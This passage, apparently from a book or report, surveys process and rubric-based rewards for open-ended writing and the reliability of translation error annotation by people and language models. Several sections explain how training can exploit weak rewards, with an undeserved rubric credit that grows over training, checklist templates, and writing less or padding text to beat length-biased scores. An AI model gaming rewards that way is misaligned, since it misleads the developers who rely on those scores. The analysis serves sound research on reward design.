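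Even the specially trained reward model was fairly inaccurate. It classified 61.3% of steps correctly on a benchmark with about equal numbers of good and bad steps, and two other language models had supplied most of the scores behind the labels. Imperfect step scores can evidently help when a known answer limits the effect of their errors. The letter about the father has no such answer, so a developer using PPR for it would need to put some other judgement in the formula.

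DG-PRM, which Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025) present in *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling*, generates its own criteria. A language model compares good and bad outputs and lists reasons why one is better. DG-PRM merges reasons that mean nearly the same thing and arranges the rest in a tree, with general criteria above more specific ones. For each new step, it picks the relevant general criteria and, if it determines that more detail is needed, adds the closest matching specific ones.

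DG-PRM also avoids setting weights. It prefers one version of a step to another only if the version is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, a relation called Pareto dominance. Suppose three versions of a sentence in the letter get these invented scores:

| Version | Accuracy | Tact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

A and B are both better than C, so the system trains the model to prefer each of them to C. It does not rank A against B, because A is more accurate and B is more tactful. Nobody has to decide how to weigh tact against accuracy, but the model also doesn't learn how to weigh them, which is often the hard part of giving advice.

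The clearest results come from PRMBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. DG-PRM raised the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's score from 69.5 to 76.5, and a much smaller model's from 52.6 to 65.2. On two tests of general conversation, with GPT-4o as the judge, training with DG-PRM did nearly as well as training on human labels for each step. The conversation results are more relevant to open-ended tasks, but they depend on one model's preferences.

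### Scoring sentences without written criteria

Step scores for open-ended tasks don't necessarily need a rubric. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *OpenPRM*, a process reward model for general instructions, from judgements of whole answers. They sampled 64 answers to each request, split them into sentences and merged nearly identical sentences into shared points on a tree. Reward models scored the whole answers, and each sentence received the average score of the answers that passed through it.

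For example, if three letters share an opening and score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the opening gets 0.6. If the two better letters then both propose a trial stay, that sentence gets 0.75. The researchers trained OpenPRM on pairs of better and worse sentences from these trees and on human preferences between whole answers.

RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. OpenPRM scored 91.1 on it, compared with 87.6 for the model it started from. Further training on pairs of whole answers raised the starting model's score only to 88.4, so most of OpenPRM's gain seems to come from the sentence pairs. Its rewards were also less tied to answer length, with the correlation between the two falling from 0.37 to 0.05.

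The researchers then used OpenPRM to guide an 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote, keeping the most promising sentences at each point. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, this raised the model's length-adjusted win rate from 34.6% to 39.9%. Choosing the best of 16 complete answers raised it to only 35.8%. But on IFEval, which checks explicit instructions such as a required word count, guiding each sentence scored 75.6%, slightly below the unaided model, while choosing among complete answers scored 80.7%. Some requirements are probably easier to check once the text is complete.

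OpenPRM is therefore a serious alternative to step-level rubrics, at least where developers have good reward models for whole answers. But it gives scores without reasons. If the sentence about the trial stay gets a low score, a developer can't tell from the score whether the proposal is unrealistic, tactless or simply common in bad letters.

### Rubrics for writing

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a writing model in *Writer-R1*. They found that how a model composes the rubric makes a large difference. Their procedure has three stages:

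- A language model proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, with a reason for each.
- It merges overlapping ones and keeps the 5 to 8 most useful, so that the reward doesn't count the same quality twice.
- It describes what a text must contain to earn each range of scores. For an argument, the descriptions might distinguish irrelevant evidence, relevant evidence and evidence whose link to the conclusion the text explains.

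The writing model sees the rubric along with the request. It trains first on the best of five sample texts for each request, then through reinforcement learning with the rubric score as the reward. The judge scores only the finished text, not the reasoning behind it. The researchers used a 4-billion-parameter writing model to compare their procedure with rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The table gives WritingBench scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

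| Training | No rubric | Rubric written in one go | Rubric written in three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the best sample | 0.725 | 0.719 | 0.816 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Not tested | 0.766 | 0.863 |

The untrained model scored 0.681. Imitation learning did not raise the score with rubrics written in one go, but added 0.091 with rubrics written in three stages. Reinforcement learning added 0.047 with either kind of rubric. Four human experts also rated the trained model higher than the original, 0.708 to 0.546. They gave 0.684 to LongWriter-Zero, the much larger model trained on rewards for whole texts.

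That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the new writing model still receives a rubric with every request after training. Rubrics can improve a text without any training. When Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rubric-based feedback and let it revise its texts, its WritingBench score reached 0.864, compared with 0.796 for its unaided answers. Rubrics may help partly because the writer can see in them what the request requires.

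### What new criteria give up

A fixed scheme lets many annotators learn the same definitions and practise them on the same examples. Researchers can then measure how consistently the annotators apply the definitions and adjust the weights, as Freitag's team did with several thousand translated segments. But nobody has practised applying a criterion written for one letter, and a developer can't tell whether people would apply it consistently unless several of them use it to judge answers to that request.

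Scores from different rubrics are also hard to compare. A reward of 0.8 may go to an excellent answer judged by demanding criteria or a mediocre answer judged by easy ones. With MQM, by contrast, a developer can count mistranslations across thousands of texts and see whether a new version of a system makes fewer.

The greater danger is that a rubric leaves out a fault altogether. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics whose criteria all had positive weights. Even with a strong judge, the results depended on whether the evaluation used the rubrics. Judges who used them preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A fixed list that included factual errors and irrelevance would have penalized both, even if a rubric's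 writer forgot them.

A weak training judge gave the model more undeserved credit than a stronger one did. Three leading language models checked criteria that the training judge had newly credited the model with meeting. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three rejected 39% of these credits on medical questions early in training and 65% later. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one of a criterion's several parts.

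Supporters of rubrics can reply that a specific criterion takes less training to apply. Deciding whether a letter addresses the husband's objection takes less practice than deciding whether a phrase is a minor error of style. Some evidence for this comes from a test in which Gunjal and colleagues had language models choose between good medical answers and deliberately worsened versions. Rubrics improved the choices of models of every size and helped the smallest most, which suggests that explicit criteria can replace some of a judge's expertise.

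Developers can also make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, while scoring all answers to the same request on the same remaining criteria. The model then can't rely on a template that satisfies a fixed checklist. This method still can't penalize a fault that the full rubric doesn't cover.

Another answer is to test the rubric against experts' judgments before using it. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this for one intermediate step, in which an agent rewrites a user's question as a search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: a rewrite should keep the user's intent, keep important names and numbers, be specific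 and be well formed. Before training, they checked that a language model using the rubric ranked strong and weak rewrites in the same order as the experts.

They combined the rubric with a measure of whether the search found the right passages. This improved retrieval by up to 6% over training with simpler rewards. One reason is that the combined reward gave the rewrites different scores in 44% of the groups sampled in training, compared with 6.5% for a reward of 0 or 1. The model learns nothing from a group whose rewrites all earn the same reward. The search measure relied on known answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the rubric would be enough without them.

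Bansal and colleagues used the same four criteria for every query, which restored shared definitions and a check against experts. Their rubric is a small fixed scheme for one kind of step. An assistant that handles many kinds of work would need many such schemes, each tested by people who know that work.

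## How far annotators, human and machine, agree

Even professional translators who share MQM's definitions agree much less than such a detailed scheme might suggest.

*Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, 2014) compared how professional translators marked errors in text translated between English and Spanish and between English and German. In each of the four directions, three to five translators annotated the same 150 sentences. The researchers chose sentences that needed only one to three corrections, so that errors would rarely overlap. The annotators still differed greatly in how much they marked. On the Spanish-to-English sentences, one found 98 errors and another 255.

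The researchers then checked, word by word, whether each pair of annotators had chosen the same error label. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 and averaged 0.30. When people judged whole translations at WMT between 2011 and 2013, kappa averaged between 0.32 and 0.40, depending on the translation direction. Some of this disagreement arises because individuals are inconsistent. When WMT judges saw the same translations twice, the kappa between their first and second judgements was at most 0.65.

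### Three causes of disagreement

Annotators often recognize the same error but disagree about where it begins or ends. One Spanish translation said that a student "había sido a Eton" (had been to Eton), where the correct verb was "había ido" (had gone). One annotator marked only "sido", as the instructions required, while another marked "había sido", perhaps because they read the verb as a unit. Word order errors are especially hard to locate, because a sentence can often be rearranged in more than one way. In German-to-English translations, annotators disagreed in 8.9% of cases about whether a sentence contained a word order error, and in 24.2% about its exact location.

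Annotators can also agree that something is wrong but put the error in different categories. A missing plural *-s* on an English noun could be a grammatical slip or a mistranslation, and a Chinese source may not show which, because Chinese nouns don't mark number. Some errors, such as "he slept the baby", fit no specific category. Annotators were supposed to put that one in the general category "grammar", but people who are unsure may pick a more specific label that seems close enough.

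The remaining cause is disagreement about whether there is an error at all. The sentence about Eton went on to use *es*, which normally means "is", for "you're". Only one of the three annotators marked it, although the researchers asked a native speaker and concluded that it was definitely an error. The others may have overlooked it or found it acceptable. Translators also differ in dialect, education and taste, and in how serious a fault must be before they mark it. In 8% to 15% of cases, depending on the translation direction, one annotator found a sentence free of errors and another did not.

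How these causes affect an agreement figure depends on how researchers calculate it. Two annotators of the Eton sentence found the same kinds of error but marked different words, so their word-level kappa was only 0.53. Their score would have been perfect if researchers had compared only the kinds of error they found.

*Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018) made this kind of sentence-level comparison for English-to-Croatian translations. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.51 on which categories of error a sentence contained, and 0.64 on whether it contained any error. They had similar training and sometimes discussed difficult sentences, which probably also raised their agreement.

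Agreement was lower on better translations. Kappa for whether a sentence contained any error was 0.80 for the worst of three translation systems and 0.51 for the best. Klubička and colleagues suggest that a good system's errors are less clear-cut, so marking them depends more on interpretation. This is a problem for labelling the work of strong AI models, whose remaining faults are likely to be subtle. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave six experts two translations of each of 40 texts, one by GPT-4 and one by a professional, and asked which was better. Most pairs of experts agreed on roughly 60% of the texts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

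### Harsh and lenient annotators

Annotators who use the same scheme can also differ in how harshly they apply it. In Freitag and colleagues' study of WMT translations, the six professionals for each language pair annotated similar amounts of text from every system. For English to German, the harshest gave 23% more penalty points than average and the most lenient gave 15% fewer. For Chinese to English, the figures were 26% more and 29% fewer.

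The annotators differed even more in their use of categories. One Chinese-to-English annotator gave almost twice the average number of points for fluency errors, while another gave little more than half the average. One English-to-German annotator hardly ever marked awkward style, and another marked it often but marked fewer accuracy errors than the rest.

These differences can reverse a comparison. Suppose an average annotator would give one German translation 4 penalty points and another 5. If the harshest annotator scores the first and the most lenient scores the second, the scores become 4.92 and 4.25, and the worse translation appears better. A developer can avoid this by having the same person annotate both.

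### Agreement between people and models

The most detailed recent figures come from Almaghout, Federmann and Gao at Apple. Their 2026 paper, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, analysed MQM annotations of English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from WMT 2023. Each segment had three independent human annotations. The segments were long, with English source texts averaging 144 words.

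They also gave the annotation guidelines to four language models and compared the results with the human annotations. The table shows average F1 scores. In the first row, two marked passages match if they share at least one character. In the rows for severities and error types, the passages must also have the same severity or type.

| What is compared | Two people | Gemini 2.5 Flash and a person | GPT-OSS-120B and a person | DeepSeek-V3.1 and a person | Qwen3.5-397B and a person |
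|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping marks | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Share of characters marked by both | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
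| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Segments without errors | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Two professionals reached an agreement score of only 0.51, even when a single shared character was enough for a match. They agreed more on major errors than on minor ones, and hardly at all on several rare categories. Human agreement on inconsistent terminology was 0.01.

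The low score for segments without errors partly reflects their length, since a single disputed comma can stop two annotators from agreeing that a long segment has no errors. If they disagree about one sentence in ten, and the disagreements are independent, they will agree on every sentence of a ten-sentence segment only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

The models came close to human agreement on major errors and mistranslations, except that DeepSeek-V3.1 lagged on major errors. On minor errors, they scored about half the human figure or less. Almaghout and colleagues point out that as translation quality improves, minor errors increasingly decide which system is better. These figures don't show the limit of what models can do, because stronger models than these four were available by the time the paper appeared, and the researchers turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it low for GPT-OSS.

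Agreement was lower in a second collection, of web pages translated across 70 language pairs. The score for overlapping marks was 0.36 between two people and 0.33 between a person and Gemini, the best model. Human agreement on penalty scores was particularly low for language pairs without English. For 20 of those 32 pairs, Gemini agreed with people significantly more than people agreed with each other. Almaghout and colleagues caution against treating this as proof that a model can replace annotators, because the human annotations it matched were unreliable.

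A model can still help find unreliable annotations. On English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai translations, agreement between the two rounds of human annotation was close to zero or negative. Gemini agreed with one round far more than with the other, which suggests a problem with one of them. A developer could use such a gap to choose which labels an expert should check.

Annotators using ESA, the simpler scheme without error categories, still often disagreed about where errors were. On WMT 2025 data for 14 language pairs, agreement between two ESA annotators was 0.45 for overlapping marks, 0.32 for major errors and 0.23 for minor ones. Agreement on their overall scores fell below a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667 in nearly every language pair. Researchers normally avoid drawing even tentative conclusions below that threshold, though Almaghout and colleagues doubt it is realistic for such a subjective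 task.

Comparing F1 scores from different studies is risky. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) point out in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that researchers have no established way to measure how well an automatic system detects errors. Differences within one study are therefore more informative than its absolute figures.

### Automatic error marking

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round of WMT's contest for systems that mark translation errors. The round covered 16 language pairs and used texts chosen to be hard for machines to translate. The scoring compares marks character by character and gives half credit for an error with the right location but the wrong severity. Automatic systems trailed human annotators by a wide margin, and results varied greatly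 between languages. According to Almaghout and colleagues, the best systems scored between 0.09 and 0.13, compared with 0.47 for people.

Part of the difficulty is that models can misreport an error's position. Almaghout and colleagues asked their models to give the positions of the first and last characters of each error. For every model, at least 80% of these positions did not match the words it had quoted, so the researchers searched the translation for the quoted words instead. This search can also find the wrong place if the same words occur twice.

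Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, found a better format. In their entry to the 2025 contest, a model copies out the translation, puts numbered tags around each error, and then gives a severity and category for each number. In one example, a German sentence says that a man arrived on Tuesday but forgot to bring the documents, and the translation is "He arrived on Monday but forgot the documents." The model tags "Monday" as a major mistranslation and inserts an empty tag before "the documents" for the missing words.

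The researchers tested the method on about 40,000 segments in six language pairs from WMT 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 achieved an average F1 of 0.27 when it marked errors with tags, 0.23 when it gave character positions, and 0.20 when it quoted the faulty words. xCOMET, the metric that supplied rewards in the experiments on NLLB and Tower, scored 0.17 even though it was given a reference translation.

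Tags did not help GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering. When the instructions did not ask o3 to mark only clear errors and keep spans short, it found more of the errors that people had marked, but it also marked more text that people had left alone, and its F1 fell to 0.25. With the full instructions, scores ranged from 0.18 (English to Chinese) to 0.32 (English to Japanese), so a developer can't assume that a method tested on one language will work as well on another.

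F1 treats the human annotation as correct, which is questionable. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) also checked individual marks by hand in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. In one task, models and crowd workers looked for errors in short data-based texts such as weather forecasts and football reports. In another, models looked for propaganda techniques in news articles.

The researchers reviewed 216 marks by six models on the two tasks and judged 49.5% entirely correct. They also reviewed 108 marks by crowd workers on the data-based texts and judged 45% correct, although the workers had passed a qualification test. Even the models' correct marks overlapped only 51% with human annotators' marks, and 24% if the category also had to match. Low agreement can therefore result from annotators finding different genuine errors.

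Both models and people also made real mistakes. Models often marked a genuine problem but put it in a wrong but related category, for example calling a contradiction incoherent. They sometimes flagged harmless rounding, and in a few cases misread the data. Detailed instructions helped. When the researchers removed them, Llama 3.3's F1 with expert annotations fell from 0.20 to 0.11.

Models are also much cheaper. For the data-based texts, annotating 1,000 outputs cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with the model o3-mini. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the kinds of mistake the machine labels contain.

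### A second pass over the marks

Much of the disagreement comes from errors that annotators miss, and a second look catches many of them. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators review existing marks on news translations from WMT 2023. The annotators could delete or change any mark and add new ones. They were not told whether the marks were their own, another professional's or an automatic system's.

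The table gives the results for Chinese to English and English to German as ranges. All percentages are shares of the number of errors in the first annotation.

| Source of the first annotation | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another professional | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202% |

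On a second pass, annotators kept most of their own marks but added many new ones. Roughly a quarter of the resulting Chinese-to-English errors and almost a third of the English-to-German ones were errors that the same person had missed the first time. A training method that treats unmarked text as correct will therefore reward many errors that the annotator would have marked on another reading.

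The second pass also improved agreement. For English to German, the character-level F1 between annotations by different people rose from 0.32–0.35 to 0.38–0.39 when both had gone through a second pass. Agreement on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, rose from about 57% to 65%. Nobody contributed to both sides of a comparison, so people did not agree merely because they had seen each other's marks.

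Annotators who edited automatic marks generally agreed better with the reviewed human annotations than annotators who started with unmarked text. They also took 12% less time on Chinese-to-English translations and 2% less on English-to-German ones. The automatic systems used GPT-4 and a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro, both several generations old by late 2026.

Reviewers may accept whatever errors are already marked. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in one document per language pair. Each covered one or two words that no annotator had considered wrong, and had a random category and a severity of major. On average, reviewers left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. Most reviewers kept a smaller share than these averages, but one English-to-German reviewer kept 78.8%.

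Developers can use the same method to screen reviewers before relying on them. Screening is especially important when a model supplies the first marks, because reviewers who trust the model too much would pass its mistakes into labels that appear to come from people. In an earlier experiment that Almaghout and colleagues cite, ESA annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment when they could see a model's suggestions and 0.5 when they could not. Many of the extra marks may identify genuine errors, but the higher count alone can't show this.

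Training and review do not eliminate disagreement. Yan and colleagues gave their annotators two practice rounds with feedback, then had two more experts correct the finished annotations. The resulting kappa for segments ranged from 0.23 to 0.54 across eight translation tasks. By the same measure, annotations by Freitag's team of English-to-German translations from 2020 and 2021 reached 0.21 and 0.23. The extra work seems to have helped with some tasks but made little difference to others.

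### Reliable rankings from unreliable labels

Annotators who disagree about individual errors can still rank translation systems in the same order. The two annotators in Klubička and colleagues' study marked different numbers of errors in each Croatian system's output.

| System | Errors marked by annotator 1 | Errors marked by annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 317 | 264 |
| Phrase-based with added grammatical information | 276 | 199 |
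| Neural | 178 | 132 |

The first annotator was harsher throughout, but the systems came out in the same order. When one person annotates every system, their general harshness affects all the scores and largely cancels out. Many one-off mistakes also cancel out over a large sample.

Suppose one system averages 2 penalty points per segment and another averages 2.5. Individual segments vary much more than this, because some are harder to translate and annotators notice different errors. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of such variation, is 5 points and both systems have *n* independently scored segments, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages is

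5 × √(2 / n)

With one segment from each system, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 7.1 points, far more than the real difference of 0.5. With 1,000 segments from each, the standard error falls to 0.22 points, and the difference becomes fairly clear.

To estimate how many ratings an evaluation needs, Freitag and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their data and compared the resulting ranking of ten translation systems with the ranking based on all the ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A value of 0.9 means that about two of the 45 possible pairs of systems are in the wrong order.

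An evaluation needed 951 ratings per system to reach 0.9 on average for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English. The Chinese-to-English systems were probably harder to rank because they were so similar, with seven of the eight machine systems averaging between 5.03 and 5.48 penalty points per segment.

With the total fixed at 900 ratings, the ranking of systems was more accurate when annotators rated three consecutive sentences from many documents than when they rated longer stretches of fewer documents. Rating the same sentences for every system improved the comparison, and having the same annotators rate those sentences for every system improved it further.

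### Random mistakes and shared bias

Training also combines large numbers of labels, so it can tolerate some random mistakes. But collecting more of the same labels doesn't remove a bias that annotators share.

Suppose a model writes thousands of letters to people in the position of the woman with the frail father. Some letters contain a sound sentence that proposes a trial stay, and others contain a bad one that tells the recipient to overrule her husband. A sentence receives a reward of +1 if an annotator labels it sound and −1 if the annotator labels it faulty.

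First, suppose each annotator independently gets 30% of the labels wrong. The average reward for the sound sentence is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

and the average for the bad sentence is −0.4. Training therefore favours the right sentence, although nearly a third of the labels are wrong.

Now suppose the annotators share a dislike of trial stays, which they see as a way to avoid a decision, and label 70% of these sentences faulty. The average reward for the trial-stay sentence, which is sound, falls to −0.4, the same as for the bad one. The table shows how the uncertainty in this average shrinks as labels accumulate. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of a single label, about 0.92, divided by the square root of the number of labels.

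| Number of labels | Random mistakes | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 ± 0.92 | −0.4 ± 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.4 ± 0.09 | −0.4 ± 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 ± 0.009 | −0.4 ± 0.009 |

When annotators make random mistakes, collecting more labels brings the average closer to a value that favours the sound sentence, but if they share a bias, it becomes more certain that training on those labels will teach the wrong lesson.

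Two annotators would give the trial-stay sentence the same label 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) in both cases, so their agreement would not reveal the difference. If the bias were so strong that they always called the sentence faulty, they would agree perfectly and be wrong every time. Agreement figures measure consistency, so a developer also needs an independent check on whether the labels are right.

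Almaghout and colleagues found a clear case of shared bias in translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. Annotators were instructed to give any translation in the wrong variety a score of 0, and people did so consistently, with an alpha above 0.9. The models gave these translations high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. Alpha between the models and the people was negative, which means they disagreed more than they would have by chance.

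Averaging the scores of all four models would not have removed this mistake. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that the models favour Modern Standard Arabic because their training data contain more of it, and other language models may well have the same imbalance in theirs. People can share a bias too. The crowd workers in Freitag's study tended to prefer literal translations, so hiring more of them would not have raised the rating of the free translation that professionals ranked above every machine translation.

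Reinforcement learning makes a shared bias worse, because the model changes its behaviour to earn more reward. If annotators regularly overlook a certain fault, answers with that fault can earn as much reward as sound ones, and possibly more if the fault makes them look better in other ways. Training can then reinforce the fault, which would explain why the weak rubric judge gave more undeserved credit as training went on. Random mistakes don't consistently reward any particular fault, so the model can't learn to exploit them in the same way.

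Random mistakes still increase the number of letters needed. In the example, perfect labels would separate the two sentences by 2 points, while the noisy ones separate them by only 0.8. If most of the variation in rewards comes from other parts of the letters, detecting a difference 2.5 times smaller takes about six times as many letters. Averaging also works only if the model generalizes across different sentences with the same fault. A dangerous mistake that appears in three letters out of thousands may never receive enough labels for the random errors to cancel out.

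Missed errors reduce the penalty for a fault without necessarily removing it. If annotators overlook half of the sentences that tell the woman to overrule her husband, those sentences earn 0 on average, which is still less than the +1 for a sentence that nobody marks. The errors that Riley and colleagues' annotators missed at first are less harmful if different people miss different ones than if everyone misses the same kind, because that kind then earns the same reward as good text.

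### Choosing categories and annotators for step labels

Step labelling can eliminate disagreement about where an error begins and ends, because a program can divide an answer into numbered lines, sentences or actions before annotation. People still have to decide whether a step is faulty and, if the scheme requires it, how serious the fault is and what to call it.

Each extra distinction gives annotators another chance to disagree. Klubička and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.64 on whether a sentence contained any error, but 0.04 on whether it contained a word used as the wrong part of speech. In the WMT 2023 annotations, people's F1 was 0.51 for any overlapping marks and 0.18 for grammar errors. Agreement is easier to reach on the first measure in each pair, but a model trained to predict categories has to learn from the category labels, on which annotators agree less.

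Rare error categories also give a reward model few examples to learn from. In the English-to-German annotations from Freitag's team, mistranslations made up 33.2% of all errors and inconsistencies only 0.1%. At that rate, 10,000 marked errors would include about 10 inconsistencies, far too few to train a reward model to recognize them, even if the annotators agreed on every one.

It is therefore sensible to start by asking annotators whether a step is faulty and whether the fault is minor or major. A developer should add a category only if it is common enough to learn from and training will treat it differently. In a letter of advice, a false claim about pensions might deserve its own category because a fact-checking model could help detect it. "Tactless" and "insensitive" probably should not be separate categories, since annotators would struggle to tell them apart.

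Lommel and colleagues made similar changes after their first study, merging categories that gave little useful information, such as punctuation and typography. But they split the category for function words, such as articles and prepositions, to allow more detailed analysis. Detailed categories can still help diagnose a system's weaknesses. A developer can collect them for a small sample and train on the simpler labels.

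The contest that WMT (2026) announced for 21 language pairs kept the task of marking errors and their severity. It also added a simpler task, in which a system decides only whether a segment is free of errors and ready to publish. People scored 0.10 on long segments without errors, so using only two labels doesn't guarantee agreement. A yes-or-no question is likely to work better for a short step than for a whole page.

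The best number of annotators depends on what the labels are for. If each person gets 30% of labels wrong independently, a majority vote among three is wrong 21.6% of the time, and among five 16.3%. Going from one annotator to three triples the cost but removes less than a third of the mistakes. Voting also doesn't remove mistakes caused by a bias that all the annotators share.

A developer who can afford 3,000 training labels will often do better to label 3,000 different steps once than 1,000 steps three times. Random mistakes average out about equally well either way, but the larger set covers more kinds of work. Freitag and colleagues found that ratings are more useful when spread over many documents, which supports this, although their finding concerned rankings rather than training.

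A test set needs more care, because a developer will use it to judge every later version of the model. Several people should label each step in it, ideally with a second pass to find missed errors. Steps that could cause serious harm need the same treatment, because a single wrong label matters more there. It is also worth labelling some of the training steps twice to find out how noisy the labels are.

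How answers are assigned to annotators can matter as much as the number of annotators. When training compares several answers to the same request, one person should label all of them, so that no answer is penalized just because it went to a harsher annotator. Different groups of answers should go to people with different backgrounds, to make a shared bias less likely. Machines can then do most of the labeling if experts regularly check a sample from each kind of task, including steps that every model has marked as sound.

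## What severity weights do when they become rewards

Freitag's team chose a weight of 5 for a major translation error because it ranked systems stably. Ranking systems doesn't change their translations, but a model in training changes its text to earn more reward. The weights therefore also have to reward a better text more than any easier way of avoiding penalties.

A flaw in a scoring rule that hardly affects a ranking can matter a great deal in training. If the rule penalizes long texts too heavily, it does so for every system that translates them, and their ranking mostly stays the same. But a model trained on that rule can raise its score by writing less.

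### Five scales for the same errors

Ramos and colleagues reward each token according to the severity of any error it belongs to. They tried five reward scales when training NLLB to translate from English to French. The table gives the reward per token and the resulting COMET score, where higher is better. Fine-tuning alone scored 86.01.

| Scale | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
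| Error or no error | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| MQM weights, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| The team's own scale | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| The team's own scale, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Only the team's own scale improved on fine-tuning by this measure. The MQM weights made almost no difference.

Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the jumps between rewards, since abrupt changes can make training unstable. That explanation fits the reversed MQM scale, on which a token in even a minor error loses 20 points. But the reversed version of their own scale has jumps as small as the original's, and it did no better than the MQM weights.

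The scales also differ in how much more they penalize major errors than minor ones. On the best-performing scale, a token in a minor error gets a reward 4 lower than a correct token, and a token in a major error gets one 6 lower. The penalty for a major error is therefore only 1.5 times that for a minor one, compared with five times under MQM. A gentler ratio may suit training because more of the remaining errors are minor as translations improve, and a steep scale gives them little weight. We can't tell from this experiment, because the scales also differ in size and sign, and the comparison covers only one model and one language pair.

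The sign of the reward matters because the model decides how long its text is. If every token gets a reward of at least 1, an extra word raises the total even when it is wrong, whereas if even a correct token gets −1, every extra word lowers the total. Ramos and colleagues note that PPO reduces this effect by limiting how much each update can change the model.

In Training with Annotations, Zhang and colleagues kept the usual weights for most errors but cut the weight of a non-translation from 25 to 5. In an evaluation, 25 points rightly put a garbled segment at the bottom of the scale. In training, that weight could let a few garbled segments dominate, although the model learns little from them about translating well. The change probably matters less for long passages, because their loss depends on the probability of the whole span. If each of a span's 20 tokens has a probability of 0.5,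 the model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of writing the span, so the loss is close to zero with either weight.

### Long errors

An MQM annotator gives a major error 5 penalty points however many words it covers. If a developer instead applies the penalty to every token in the span, a six-token major error receives 30 points and a one-token major error receives 5.

This can penalize a minor error more than a major one. Suppose the annotator of the medicine leaflet marks only "least" in "at least two tablets", and the word is a single token. As a major error, it loses 5 points, while a clumsy but harmless phrase of six tokens, marked minor, loses 6. The gap is wider on the scale that worked best for Ramos and colleagues, where the clumsy phrase loses 24 points compared with correct text and the dangerous dosage error loses 6.

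The penalty also depends on where an annotator draws the boundary. In the sentence about Eton, the annotator who marked "había sido" would impose twice the penalty of the one who marked only "sido". A developer can avoid both problems by dividing the 5 points among the tokens in the span, or by penalizing the span as a unit, as Training with Annotations does.

### Long answers

Suppose a 100-word answer contains one minor error and a 600-word answer contains three. Summed penalties favour the short answer, which loses 1 point instead of 3. Penalties per 100 words favour the long one, which loses 0.5 instead of 1.

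Neither rule measures whether the reader needed the other 500 words. A model trained on the sum learns to be brief, while one trained on the rate can dilute its errors by adding correct but useless text.

Automatic metrics can add their own length bias. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined up to five consecutive segments of error-free translation and scored the passage at each length with six metrics. In all ten language pairs, every metric scored the five-segment passage lower than the single segment. The drop ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points on a 100-point scale where a minor error lowers the score by 4 points, so the largest drop was more than the penalty for three minor errors.

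The researchers traced the bias of one metric, MetricX, to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors. MetricX had apparently learned that long texts tend to contain errors.

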